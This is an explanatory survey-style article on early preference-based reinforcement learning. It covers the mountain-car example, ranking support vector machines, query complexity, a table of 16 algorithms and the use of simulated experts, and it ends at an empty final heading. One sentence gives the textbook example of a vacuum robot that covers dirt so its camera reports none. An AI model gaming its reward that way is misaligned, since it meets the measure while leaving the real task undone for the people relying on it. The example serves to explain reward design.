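# Preference-based reinforcement learning before deep networks: limits of scale and evaluation with simulated experts

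## How an agent learns from comparisons of its behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward as it acts and tries to make that reward as large as possible over time. Preference-based methods replace the reward with the choices of an expert, who may be a person or a program standing in for one. The expert compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent has to work out the expert's goal from a series of such choices.

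Researchers developed the early methods between about 2010 and 2017, the dates of the oldest and newest algorithms in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). These methods mostly ran on small control problems, board games and single robots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published the first large study to combine preferences with deep neural networks.

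### A car that must climb a hill

One of those small problems, the mountain car, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A car sits in a valley and must get to the top of a steep hill, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up. The car has to roll back and forth between the slopes to build up enough speed.

The *state* of the car is its position and its speed. In the version that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, used to test their algorithm of that name, the car starts at position −0.5 with speed 0. At each time step the agent picks one of three *actions*, −1, 0 or 1, which set the car's acceleration. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. "Always accelerate forwards" is a policy, and a bad one, because the car gets stuck. "Accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving" is a much better one. Running a policy produces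 a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ),

which in APRIL's mountain car lasts at most 1,000 steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The *return* of a trajectory is Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The mountain car is usually penalised for every step before it reaches the top. If the penalty and γ are both 1, a car that arrives after 150 steps has a return of −150 and a car that takes 400 steps has a return of −400. The policy's actions and the car's movements may be partly random, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

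### Why compare behaviours at all

Writing a reward for the mountain car takes one line, but it can be hard for other tasks. Wirth and colleagues give four reasons.

The agent may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. The reward may have to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it. Even the mountain car has this problem, since every run that doesn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps earns the same −1,000, however close the car came. A designer can add a bonus for height, but then has to balance it against the penalty. Some outcomes call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms can't handle, so the designer has to make up a finite one. If a task has several goals, someone also has to decide how much each counts relative to the others.

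*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives two examples of outcomes that are hard to score with a number. An earlier study of cancer treatment had scored the death of a patient as −60, which is an arbitrary value. In football, almost anyone can say that a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much.

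The older alternative to writing a reward by hand was to learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert performs the task and the agent infers a reward that would explain the performance. This works only if the expert can perform the task. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, point out that someone who cannot steer a complex robot may still recognise when it moves well. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, considered a more extreme case, swarms of small robots, where the expert can hardly demonstrate one robot's behaviour and usually doesn't know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. They also note that a human teacher and a robot have different bodies, so the robot may be unable to copy a demonstration, whereas it can carry out any behaviour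 it has produced itself.

Comparisons also let the agent outperform the expert. An agent that has only the expert's demonstrations gets no feedback on anything else it tries, so, as Wirth and colleagues note, it cannot improve on them.

This work largely assumed, rather than established, how much easier comparing is for the expert. Akrour and colleagues called preference learning only "allegedly less demanding" than inverse reinforcement learning. Each answer to a comparison also carries at most one bit of information. For this reason, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone "very inefficient" and use demonstrations to narrow the search before the comparisons start. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for teaching robots skills, still starts from the observation that people without expertise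 can compare videos of a robot, but the robot needs too many of their answers.

### A decision process with preferences in place of rewards

The standard mathematical description of a problem like the mountain car is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Wirth and colleagues define a version without rewards, the *Markov decision process with preferences*. It has six parts, (S, A, μ, δ, γ, ρ):

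- S and A are the sets of states and actions.
- μ is the probability of starting in each state.
- δ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ is the discount factor.
- ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂.

Only ρ is new, and it replaces the reward. It is a probability because the expert can make mistakes. The agent observes only a finite list of answers drawn from ρ. Many algorithms therefore assume a formula for ρ, called a response model.

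The agent tries to find the policy that agrees best with the expert's answers. In the simplest reading, a policy agrees with the answer τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. Satisfying one answer can mean violating another, particularly if the expert sometimes errs, so the algorithms minimise the sum of a loss over all the answers. The algorithms in the survey give every answer the same weight, although a comparison involving a wrecked robot should arguably count for more.

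Fürnkranz and colleagues drop the common simplification that the expert always prefers one of the two trajectories. If one course of treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another causes less toxicity, an expert may reasonably decline to rank them. There may then be no single best policy, only a set of policies that no other policy beats.

### The learning loop

Most of the methods go round a loop. In the 2011 algorithm of Akrour and colleagues it has four steps:

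1. The agent runs a policy and shows the expert the resulting behaviour.
2. The expert ranks it against the behaviours the agent showed earlier.
3. The agent refits its model of the expert's preferences to all the answers so far.
4. The agent searches for a policy that does well according to the model, and returns to step 1 with it.

The first comparison is difficult because randomly chosen policies tend to do nothing interesting and are hard to rank. The algorithm therefore generates a batch of random policies, picks the one with the most varied behaviour, and pairs it with the one that differs from it most. The expert starts by ranking these two.

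Step 4 doesn't involve the expert, so the agent can try many policies for each question it asks. It makes random changes to its best policy, runs each variant, scores the result with its model and keeps the best. The score includes a bonus for behaviour unlike anything in the archive, because a model fitted to old behaviour can't reliably score new behaviour.

APRIL keeps the loop but has the expert compare each new trajectory only with the best one so far. It also changes how the agent chooses the new trajectory: the agent estimates how good the preferred trajectory is likely to be after the comparison, allowing for the expert to prefer either one. Choosing comparisons for what they will contribute to learning is called active query selection.

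In the mountain car task, the first trajectories might show the car moving back and forth near the bottom of the valley. The expert prefers the trajectory in which the car climbs a little higher, the agent adjusts its model to favour climbing, and the car gets further up the slope in the next trajectory. A person could easily make these early choices, even though the step penalty would give all the failed runs the same return.

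The comparisons often came from a *simulated expert* instead of a person. A simulated expert is a program that answers preference queries using a known reward, a target policy or a fixed rule. APRIL's mountain-car expert, for instance, uses a rule that favours the car that reaches the top soonest or, if none does, the one that gets closest.

Some methods learn from a fixed set of preferences instead of collecting new ones as the agent learns. Chess is a natural example because annotators have already evaluated the moves and positions of many published games.

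### What the expert compares

An expert can compare actions, states or whole trajectories.

An *action preference* is a judgement that action a₁ is better than action a₂ in state s. Action preferences are convenient for the algorithm, since a policy only has to pick the preferred action in each state, but they are harder for the expert to provide. For example, to judge whether the car should accelerate forwards or backwards when it stands still on the valley floor, the expert has to know how the rest of the run would go after each action.

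A *state preference* says that state s₁ is better than state s₂, or more exactly that some action in s₁ is better than every action available in s₂. The expert no longer has to compare individual moves but still has to look ahead. Chess annotations contain both action and state preferences. Annotators use marks such as "good move" to rank actions and marks such as "White has the upper hand" to rank positions. Fürnkranz and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because an excellent move may be the only way to avoid disaster and still leave the player in a poor position.

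A *trajectory preference* says that one trajectory is better than another. It is the most common type of preference and the most general, because an action preference amounts to a comparison of two one-step trajectories from the same state. Wirth and colleagues consider it arguably the least demanding type for the expert, who can judge by the outcomes. The algorithm then has the harder task of determining which of perhaps hundreds of actions made one trajectory better, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. The two trajectories also need to begin in the same state. Otherwise the expert may prefer one because it started in a better state, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate this effect from that of a better policy.

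The length of the trajectory matters too, because judging short trajectories requires some of the foresight needed for action preferences. Wilson and colleagues use snippets of only 10 steps for the mountain car, on the grounds that short clips are easier for an expert to assess. Such clips are probably easier to watch, but one of a car rolling backwards looks good only to someone who knows that rolling backwards helps.

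### What the agent learns from the answers

The agent can learn a policy directly from the expert's comparisons, or it can first learn a model of the expert's preferences, which may be a preference relation or a utility function.

Wilson and colleagues learn a *policy* directly. They assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would have done. Each of the expert's answers changes how probable the candidate policies are, and after enough answers the agent adopts the most probable one it has found. This approach needs a sensible measure of the distance between two trajectories, which is hard to define in many tasks.

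A *preference relation* predicts which of two options the expert would choose without scoring either. Fürnkranz and colleagues train a separate classifier for each pair of actions. The mountain car would need three: forwards against backwards, forwards against coasting, and backwards against coasting. In each state, every classifier votes for one of its two actions, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. With k actions there are k(k−1)/2 classifiers, so the method suits problems with few actions.

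A *utility function* U gives every trajectory a score, such that U(τ₁) > U(τ₂) when the expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂. This is useful because the agent can then score trajectories that the expert has never seen. A utility resembles a return, but only the order of the scores has to be right. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) observe in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and shorter survey, that the utility of a trajectory can change whenever a new preference comes in, while a reward function stays fixed.

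Most of the utility-based methods use a linear form:

U(τ) = θ·ψ(τ) = θ₁ψ₁(τ) + θ₂ψ₂(τ) + …

Here ψ(τ) is a list of *features*, numbers describing the trajectory, and θ is a list of weights the agent must learn. Suppose the mountain car has two features: the greatest height it reached, as a fraction of the hill's height, and the share of the 1,000 steps it used. Car A reaches the top after 400 steps, so ψ(A) = (1.0, 0.4). Car B gets 60% of the way up and runs out of time, so ψ(B) = (0.6, 1.0). The agent begins with the arbitrary weights (1, 1), and the expert prefers A.

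| Trajectory | Height reached | Share of time used | U with θ = (1, 1) | U with θ = (0.77, −1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.69 |

With its starting weights, the agent wrongly ranks B above A. The weights in the last column come from a ranking support vector machine, the fitting rule that Akrour and colleagues and several other groups used. It looks for the smallest weights that score each preferred trajectory at least 1 higher than the one it was compared with, and adds a penalty wherever the answers make that impossible. With a single answer, the weights are the features of A minus those of B, (0.4, −0.6), divided by the squared length of that difference, 0.52, which gives (0.77, −1.15). Greater height now raises a car's score, and more time lowers it.

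The expert's answer shows only that 0.4θ₁ is greater than 0.6θ₂, which doesn't prove that these weights are right. The weights (2, 1), which reward slowness, also satisfy this inequality. Comparing A with a car that reaches the top after 800 steps would rule out (2, 1), because the two cars differ only in time, but comparing A with a car that never leaves the valley floor would not.

Once it has a utility, the agent still needs a policy that scores well. If every feature is a sum over the steps of the trajectory, as the share of time used is, the utility splits into a score for each step, and the agent can use those scores as a reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Some features, such as the greatest height reached, are not sums because they depend on the trajectory as a whole. With such features, the agent can instead use *direct policy search*, in which it tries out whole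 policies, scores the trajectories they produce and keeps the parameters that do best.

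## The published tasks, their size and who supplied the preferences

The closest thing to a full list of these methods is a table in the survey by Wirth and colleagues. It has 16 rows of algorithms and 19 columns of tasks, with a mark wherever researchers tried an algorithm on a task. Five rows cover two papers each, so the table represents 21 papers.

Seven rows come from groups that each worked on a single application. Four are in robotics. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to a person. Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015) taught a simulated robot to move household objects safely, for example when carrying a glass of water past a laptop. Gritsenko and Berenson (2014) planned a robot's motions for unhanging a wheel, and Zucker and colleagues (2010) planned a robot's movement over terrain. Two are in board games. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012, 2015) learned to evaluate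 chess positions from annotated games, and Runarsson and Lucas (2012, 2014) learned to evaluate Othello positions from the moves players chose. Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) worked on dialogue.

The other nine rows are general algorithms, which their designers mostly tried on standard test problems. They include the 2011 algorithm of Akrour and colleagues, APRIL, and the methods of Wilson and colleagues and Fürnkranz and colleagues. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) used three standard problems and a small humanoid robot, the Nao. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues) used a simulation of cancer treatment. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) describes an algorithm that learns without a model of how the environment responds to actions. The last two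 rows are a 2013 algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz and the deep-network study by Christiano and colleagues (2017), which used Atari video games and simulated robots.

### The 16 algorithms

The size of a problem can mean the number of features or the number of policy parameters, and few papers give both. The number of features is the number of weights that must be estimated from the expert's answers. The policy parameters are usually adjusted by the agent on its own between questions.

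The first four rows of the table below come from the papers themselves, and "not reported" means the figure is not in the paper. The other rows come mainly from the survey, and a dash means the figure is not in the survey. The row for the deep-network study uses that study's own preference counts, because the survey's figure of "several hundred" is too low for the Atari games.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Features or policy parameters | Preferences | Source of preferences |
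|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | 4 × 4 grid; robot in a maze; two robots exploring together | Robots: 121 policy weights, under 1,000 features | About 30 behaviours ranked (grid), 39 (maze); not reported for two robots | Simulated expert |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 (APRIL) | Mountain car; cancer treatment | 37 and 397 policy weights; features not reported | About 15 on each task | Simulated expert |
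| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Grid; pole balanced on a cart; bicycle; Nao robot | 25 features; 9 features; 210 policy weights; 13 or 20 states | 30; 2; 15; 10 or 24 | Simulated expert; not reported for the Nao |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2013 and 2014 | Cancer treatment | 2 policy weights | Not reported | Simulated expert |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Atari games; simulated robots | Deep networks | About 5,500 human answers (Atari), 700 (robots) | People and simulated expert |
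| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Cancer treatment and two other tasks | – | – | Simulated expert |
| Gritsenko and Berenson, 2014 | Unhanging a wheel | – | – | Live person |
| Jain and colleagues, 2013 and 2015 | Moving household objects (35 tasks) | – | 20 rounds of feedback; number of preferences unclear | Live person |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, 2015 | Handing over a bottle | – | Unclear | Live person |
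| Runarsson and Lucas, 2012 and 2014 | Othello | – | – | Inferred from play |
| Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | Dialogue | – | – | Recorded ratings |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Four control tasks, including mountain car, cart-pole and bicycle | – | About 15 (cart-pole), 20 (bicycle) | Simulated expert |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013 | Three standard tasks | One value per state and pair of actions | – | Simulated expert |
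| Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2012 and 2015 | Chess | 15 features | 2.12 million for the best results | Recorded annotations |
| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Four standard tasks | No fixed number | "A small number" | Simulated expert |
| Zucker and colleagues, 2010 | Movement over terrain | – | – | Live person |

Some entries are better supported than others. The query counts for Wilson and colleagues come from Akrour and colleagues, who compared their own method with Wilson's. Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 survey reports that Wilson's expert answered from a known target policy. The abstract of Fürnkranz and colleagues describes preferences based on utilities observed for trajectories, which means the expert was a program. The "simulated expert" label for the 2013 algorithm of Wirth and Fürnkranz and the 2016 algorithm of Wirth and colleagues is based on the survey's general description of work on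 standard tasks. The entry for Gritsenko and Berenson is based on their title, which includes the phrase "from human preferences".

### Did most papers use simulated experts?

Whether most of the experts in this literature were programs, as a reader could easily conclude, depends on what one counts.

| Source of preferences | General algorithms | Applied work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated expert only | 7 | 0 |
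| Simulated expert, with one task unreported | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated expert and people | 1 | 0 |
| Live person | 0 | 4 |
| Recorded human judgements | 0 | 2 |
| Inferred from play | 0 | 1 |

In seven of the 16 rows, the only expert was simulated. Adding *Programming by Feedback*, where the one doubtful case is the Nao, makes eight, exactly half. There is a bare majority only if Christiano and colleagues, who also used people, are included. Counting papers instead of rows gives similar proportions, with 9, 10 or 11 out of 21.

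It is fair to say that most experiments used simulated experts, but doubtful that most papers did. The survey's table marks 32 experiments, and in 22 of them the preferences came only from a simulated expert. General algorithms account for this majority because their designers usually tried them on several tasks, while each of the seven applied rows has a single mark.

Every general algorithm had a simulated expert for at least some of its tasks, while none of the applied work appears to have relied on one. This is roughly what one would expect, because a program can easily compute which of two cars got further up a hill, but nobody has a formula for how comfortable it is to be handed a bottle by a robot.

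Of the seven projects in the applied column, only the four in robotics had people answer preference queries. The chess annotators marked moves and positions for human readers, and their symbols were turned into preferences years later. Sugiyama's preferences started out as numerical ratings. The Othello algorithm assumed that the move a player chose was better than the moves the player passed over, which is close to learning from demonstrations. Even in the robotics projects, people did more than compare. In Kupcsik's they could also give marks from 1 to 10, and in Jain's they could correct a trajectory instead of ranking it.

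### Toy problems and a few dozen answers

The survey describes three applications at length: the bottle handover, the household objects and chess. According to Wirth and colleagues, nearly all the other approaches were tried on "toy domains", with preferences derived from trajectory returns.

The survey's table suggests that "nearly all" is too strong. Apart from the three showcased applications, it has thirteen rows, and four of these (Othello, dialogue, the wheel and movement over terrain) are not classic toy problems. The other nine fit that description only if it includes Atari games and simulated robots, which the survey calls "more complex toy domains".

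The phrase "derived from returns" is also imprecise, because it suggests that a program added up a numerical reward for each trajectory and preferred the larger total. Some of the experts used other fixed rules to produce all their answers. The maze expert of Akrour and colleagues favoured the robot that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie when the difference was small. Wilson's expert consulted a target policy. The cancer expert of Busa-Fekete and colleagues had no single score. It put survival first, and between two surviving patients it preferred a treatment only if that treatment was at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size.

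The survey's figure for the number of preferences matches the published counts more closely. It says that the best methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences to compute an optimal policy on the classic tasks. Most of the counts in the first three rows and in Wilson's fall in that range. The exception is the cart-pole in *Programming by Feedback*, which took only two on average. However, "optimal" is an overstatement. The 39 behaviours in the maze were enough to get the robot to the goal area, but not necessarily by the fastest route.

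Outside the classic tasks, the numbers of preferences are far larger, and they don't rise consistently with the size of the problem. APRIL tuned 397 policy weights with about 15 rankings, whereas the chess program had only 15 features and did best with 2.12 million preferences. Policy weights and features are different measures of size, and the chess preferences were noisy by-products of annotation that no algorithm had selected for their usefulness. Still, plotting preferences against parameters across the whole table would reveal very little.

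### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table also cannot show which algorithm was best. Wirth and colleagues found few cases in which two papers reported results on the same task. Even then, the papers often differed in noise, features or the actions allowed, and some removed the conditions that normally end a run. They concluded that "a satisfactory comparison of algorithms is currently not possible".

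Cancer treatment is one of the better tasks to compare, since at least three of the rows share it. In each version, a simulated patient has a tumour size and a toxicity level, and the agent chooses a dose each month. A 2011 conference paper, which Fürnkranz and colleagues later extended, offered four doses over six months. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues allowed any dose between 0 and 1, doubled the treatment to twelve months and added random variation to the patient's progress. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tried both six and twelve months and put the noise in the agent's observations of the patient.

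The goals differ too. APRIL's expert preferred the lower sum of final tumour size and final toxicity, and the paper reports that sum. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report the death rate, the final tumour size and the highest toxicity reached during treatment. A policy could do well on one paper's measures and badly on the other's, so the two sets of results cannot be put on one scale.

The papers also differ in what they count as one ranking. In APRIL a ranking is a single comparison, but in the 2011 algorithm it places a behaviour among all the earlier ones. The 39 behaviours shown in the maze therefore give the agent 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairwise orderings to learn from. The expert doesn't have to judge every pair, because many orderings follow from others. But even the most efficient sorting method needs at least 154 yes-or-no comparisons for 39 items in the worst case. By that count, the maze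 is well above the survey's range of 5 to 40.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues did not report how many preferences they used, which matters for the same reason. They stopped learning after 5,000 simulated treatments, but the number of preferences could be much larger, because their algorithm estimates which of two policies is better by comparing every run of one with every run of the other. Forty runs of each would give 1,600 comparisons for that one pair of policies, which a program can easily answer but no doctor would sit through.

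In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues directly compare their two queries on the cart-pole with about 15 for Wilson and colleagues. But Wilson's expert judged short clips, while Akrour's judged demonstrations of up to 3,000 steps, and Akrour's agent had already estimated how the cart moves from 33,000 recorded transitions. Two queries about long demonstrations may well be more efficient than 15 about short clips, but the query counts alone don't establish that.

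### What the table leaves out

The 16 rows are not a random sample of the field. At least seven include work by one or more of the survey's four authors. Some work with people is missing. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, had a human expert state preferences directly to a small e-puck robot, but it has no row of its own. The survey's definition of the field also excludes some work, such as methods that add human advice to a numerical reward, even when the advice takes the form of preferences. A wider definition could easily change the balance between people and programs as sources of preferences.

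A bigger gap is that the table omits unpublished failures. A group that tried preference learning on a large task and got nowhere would probably have published nothing, or only results on a smaller task where the method worked. The table would look much the same whether researchers had tried larger problems and failed or had never tried them. It shows that the published tasks were mostly small, but explaining why requires looking at how the algorithms work.

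In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues say that they emulated the expert "for the sake of reproducibility", which is a good reason, because another group can rerun a fixed rule exactly. In *Programming by Feedback*, simulating the user also let them set how often the user made mistakes and see how this affected learning. Time and money may also have been reasons, since a human expert would have had to take part in hundreds of repeated runs. APRIL's results are averages over 101 runs, and at about 15 rankings a run, a person would have had to make some 1,500 judgements for each curve on the graph.

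## Why few comparisons required small, hand-designed feature spaces

On the classic test problems, agents typically had between 5 and 40 answers to learn from. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if the agent could have predicted it. This limits how much an agent can learn about the expert's goal, especially when the utility function has many features.

### How many comparisons it takes to find the weights

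In a linear utility U(τ) = θ·ψ(τ) with D features, doubling all the weights doubles every score but leaves the order of the trajectories the same, so only the direction of θ matters. Directions in D dimensions correspond to points on a sphere whose surface has D − 1 dimensions, just as compass directions correspond to points on a circle.

Suppose the agent wants to come within an angle ε of the expert's direction. A patch of that radius covers very roughly a fraction ε^(D−1) of the sphere, so there are about (1/ε)^(D−1) patches to choose from. The best possible comparison rules out half of those that remain. The agent therefore needs about

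(D − 1) · log₂(1/ε)

comparisons. With ε = 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, that is 3.3 comparisons for each dimension of the surface.

| Features (D) | Perfect comparisons needed for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13 |
| 16 | 50 |
| 121 | 400 |
| 700 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 |

The formula leaves out constant factors, which add fewer than ten comparisons to each row. APRIL used about 15 answers on each of its tasks, and 15 answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities. At this precision, that is enough for about five features, and 40 answers are enough for about 13.

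Real experts convey less information than this. An expert who errs at random one time in ten conveys at most 0.53 bits per answer, which nearly doubles every figure in the table.

The choice of questions matters even more. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied how many comparisons it takes to rank n objects with known positions in d dimensions. The minimum is on the order of 2d·log₂ n, or about 27 for 100 objects in two dimensions. Comparing only pairs whose order can't yet be deduced keeps the number within a constant multiple of d·log n on average. Picking pairs at random requires almost all of the 4,950 possible comparisons to be reasonably sure of the full ranking, because most answers already follow from earlier ones.

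Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that an algorithm can come close to the theoretical limit when the expert makes no errors. For m features, it recovers the weights to within a distance ε with on the order of m·log(√m/ε) comparisons. It runs a binary search along one dimension of the weights at a time, and each answer removes at least two-fifths of the remaining range.

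But the algorithm has to construct pairs of options whose features differ in exactly the way it specifies, which is hard for a robot. A robot can only produce feature values by running a policy and observing the result, and in APRIL Akrour and colleagues describe working backwards from a behaviour to a policy as "notoriously difficult". If the agent has to use whatever pairs it is given, it may never recover the weights. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the expert's weights are all known to be positive or zero, and one option in each pair is higher on every feature. The expert's answers are then predictable, so the agent learns nothing from them, however many pairs it sees.

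### Why a good policy can need fewer

The 2011 maze experiment seems to contradict this arithmetic. A full ranking of 39 behaviours provides at most 154 bits, which is enough to find the direction in about 47 dimensions. The utility function probably had several hundred features (Akrour and colleagues say only that there were fewer than 1,000), yet the robot learned to reach the goal area.

The agent only needs a good policy, and many inaccurate utilities lead to one. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that collects food for a person. A small grid holds an apple, a cherry, some corn and a pear. The robot can make only four moves, and it can ask the person to rate any item. Walls block most of the routes, so only two could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so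 the ratings of those two items can't affect the decision, and the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. If it could ask the person to compare the two routes directly, it would need only one answer.

Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so picking the best of k candidate policies takes at least log₂ k comparisons, however many features there are. For 1,000 candidates, that minimum is ten. An agent with no features would need 999, because each comparison would eliminate only one candidate. Features reduce the number needed by letting one answer rule out many candidates.

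More recent methods choose their questions accordingly. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they agree on some chosen measure, such as how they rank trajectories, and avoids questions that would only tell equivalent ones apart. It reports gains of up to 85% over earlier methods in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains.

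This saving requires a lot of computation, because the method of Lindner and colleagues needs a list of policies that might be optimal. To get one, it repeatedly draws a reward function that fits the answers so far and computes a near-optimal policy for it. Ge and colleagues also consider an agent that only has to predict an error-free expert's answers and doesn't have to recover the weights. Even for this agent, the number of randomly drawn comparisons that guarantees success grows in proportion to the number of features.

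### How a ranking support vector machine fills the gap

An agent with fewer answers than features will usually find many sets of weights that agree with everything the expert has said. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues take this for granted: the rankings are always few compared with the features, so they assume that at least one consistent set of weights exists. The agent still has to choose among them, and the most common rule for doing so was the ranking support vector machine, which fitted the weights in the earlier mountain-car example. In full, it solves the following problem:

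minimise ½‖θ‖² + C·Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to θ·(ψ(τᵢ⁺) − ψ(τᵢ⁻)) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i,

where τᵢ⁺ is the trajectory the expert preferred and τᵢ⁻ is the other one. The first inequality is the margin constraint. Without the required gap of 1, weights arbitrarily close to zero would do. Keeping the weights small while the gap stays at 1 amounts to choosing the direction that separates the winners from the losers most clearly. The slack ξᵢ allows the machine to violate a constraint at a price of C per unit. The price was 1 in the 2011 algorithm and 100 in APRIL.

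In the mountain car example, the first answer favoured a car that reached the top after 400 steps over one that got 60% of the way up. From that answer alone, this rule gave weights of 0.77 for height and −1.15 for time.

Suppose the expert also prefers the 400-step car to one that takes 800 steps. These cars differ only in time, by 0.4, so the new constraint is −0.4θ₂ ≥ 1. With C = 100, the solution becomes (0, −2.5). Both of the expert's answers are correct, but time alone explains them, so the utility now ignores height. Every car that fails to reach the top gets the same score, as it did under the step penalty that the preferences were supposed to replace. A third answer, comparing two failed cars that got 90% and 60% of the way up, changes the solution to (3.33, −2.5), so the utility depends on height again.

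Fitting weights for two features thus took three well-chosen answers. The fitted weight vector is always a weighted sum of the feature differences the expert has judged. With 15 answers and several hundred features, it lies in a subspace of at most 15 dimensions, and any feature on which the compared trajectories never differed gets a weight of zero. That zero is a sensible default, but it comes from the fitting rule rather than from evidence about what the expert wants.

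### Why the agent needed two descriptions of a policy

All the features so far describe behaviour. It would be more convenient to learn the utility as a function of the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The agent could then search for the parameters with the highest score without running each policy.

Akrour and colleagues argue that learning an expert's preferences directly from a policy's parameters doesn't work, because the expert judges what the robot does, and a tiny change in the parameters can change that completely. For example, a robot heading straight for a wall in a maze might turn left if its network's output is slightly above zero and right if it is slightly below. A small adjustment to one weight can then send the robot to a different part of the maze. Conversely, swapping two hidden neurons, along with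 their connections, changes the parameters a lot but leaves the behaviour exactly the same. The distance between two sets of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how differently the expert would judge them.

In Akrour and colleagues' method, the agent uses the parameters to run a policy and a separate list of behavioural features to score it. In a 2011 maze experiment, they compared this with a version that learned the utility from the network's 121 parameters. That version learned very little, and it reached good behaviour no faster than a baseline that had no learned utility and showed the expert every candidate.

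The behavioural feature space worked better because similar behaviours had similar features there, so a simple weighted sum could rank them. Counting bits would have suggested the opposite result, if the behavioural features did number in the hundreds, because finding a direction in 121 dimensions takes about 400 perfect comparisons and finding one in several hundred dimensions takes more. The number of features is evidently only part of why these methods stayed small.

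The argument against learning from parameters also has exceptions. Kupcsik and colleagues used the policy's parameters as inputs to the utility for a robot that handed bottles to people. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, this approach suits tasks with low-dimensional policies. The robot had to adapt its stiffness and the path of its hand, and a small change in either probably makes little difference to the person taking the bottle. The approach is much harder to apply to a neural network that steers a robot past obstacles.

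### APRIL's artificial ranking test

APRIL picks each new trajectory τ for how good the winner is likely to be when the expert compares it with the current best trajectory, τ*. To estimate this, it averages over all the weights that agree with the answers so far:

EUS(τ) = average over consistent θ of max(θ·ψ(τ), θ·ψ(τ*)).

The abbreviation stands for "expected utility of selection". Calculating the average takes too much computation when there are many features, so Akrour and colleagues approximate it. The agent fits one support vector machine assuming the expert will prefer the new trajectory and another assuming the expert won't. The two solutions stand in for the two groups of consistent weights. The agent also estimates how likely each outcome is from how easily the corresponding machine could satisfy the constraints.

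To test how well the approximation holds up, they built an artificial problem with no robot, no policy and no errors, and ran it in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions. In each run, a program drew a random direction as the true utility and generated 1,000 random points as candidates. At each step, the criterion picked a candidate, and the program ranked it against the best one so far. They measured success by the true utility of the best candidate found, averaged over 101 runs.

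Of the three comparison methods, one estimated the average directly from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, one picked candidates at random, and one picked the candidates with the largest single coordinate.

The approximation did well, and the paper says it "degrades gracefully" as the number of dimensions rises. One reason for the decline is that the support vector machine finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of consistent weights, and in high dimensions that centre is a worse substitute for the set's average. Random selection caught up as the number of dimensions increased. Picking the largest coordinate worked surprisingly well early on in low dimensions but got worse in higher ones.

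The gaps between methods at each dimension suggest that APRIL's advantage over random choice shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The raw scores are weaker evidence because they can't be compared across dimensions: the way the program generated the points makes their typical utility about ten times smaller at 100 dimensions than at 10. The estimate from 10,000 samples also became less accurate with dimension, so the test had no reliable standard for judging the methods at 100 dimensions. I would therefore be cautious about concluding that well-chosen questions stop helping just when the agent needs them most. The test also stopped at 100 dimensions, although the maze experiment a year earlier may have had several times as many features.

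### Features from an expert

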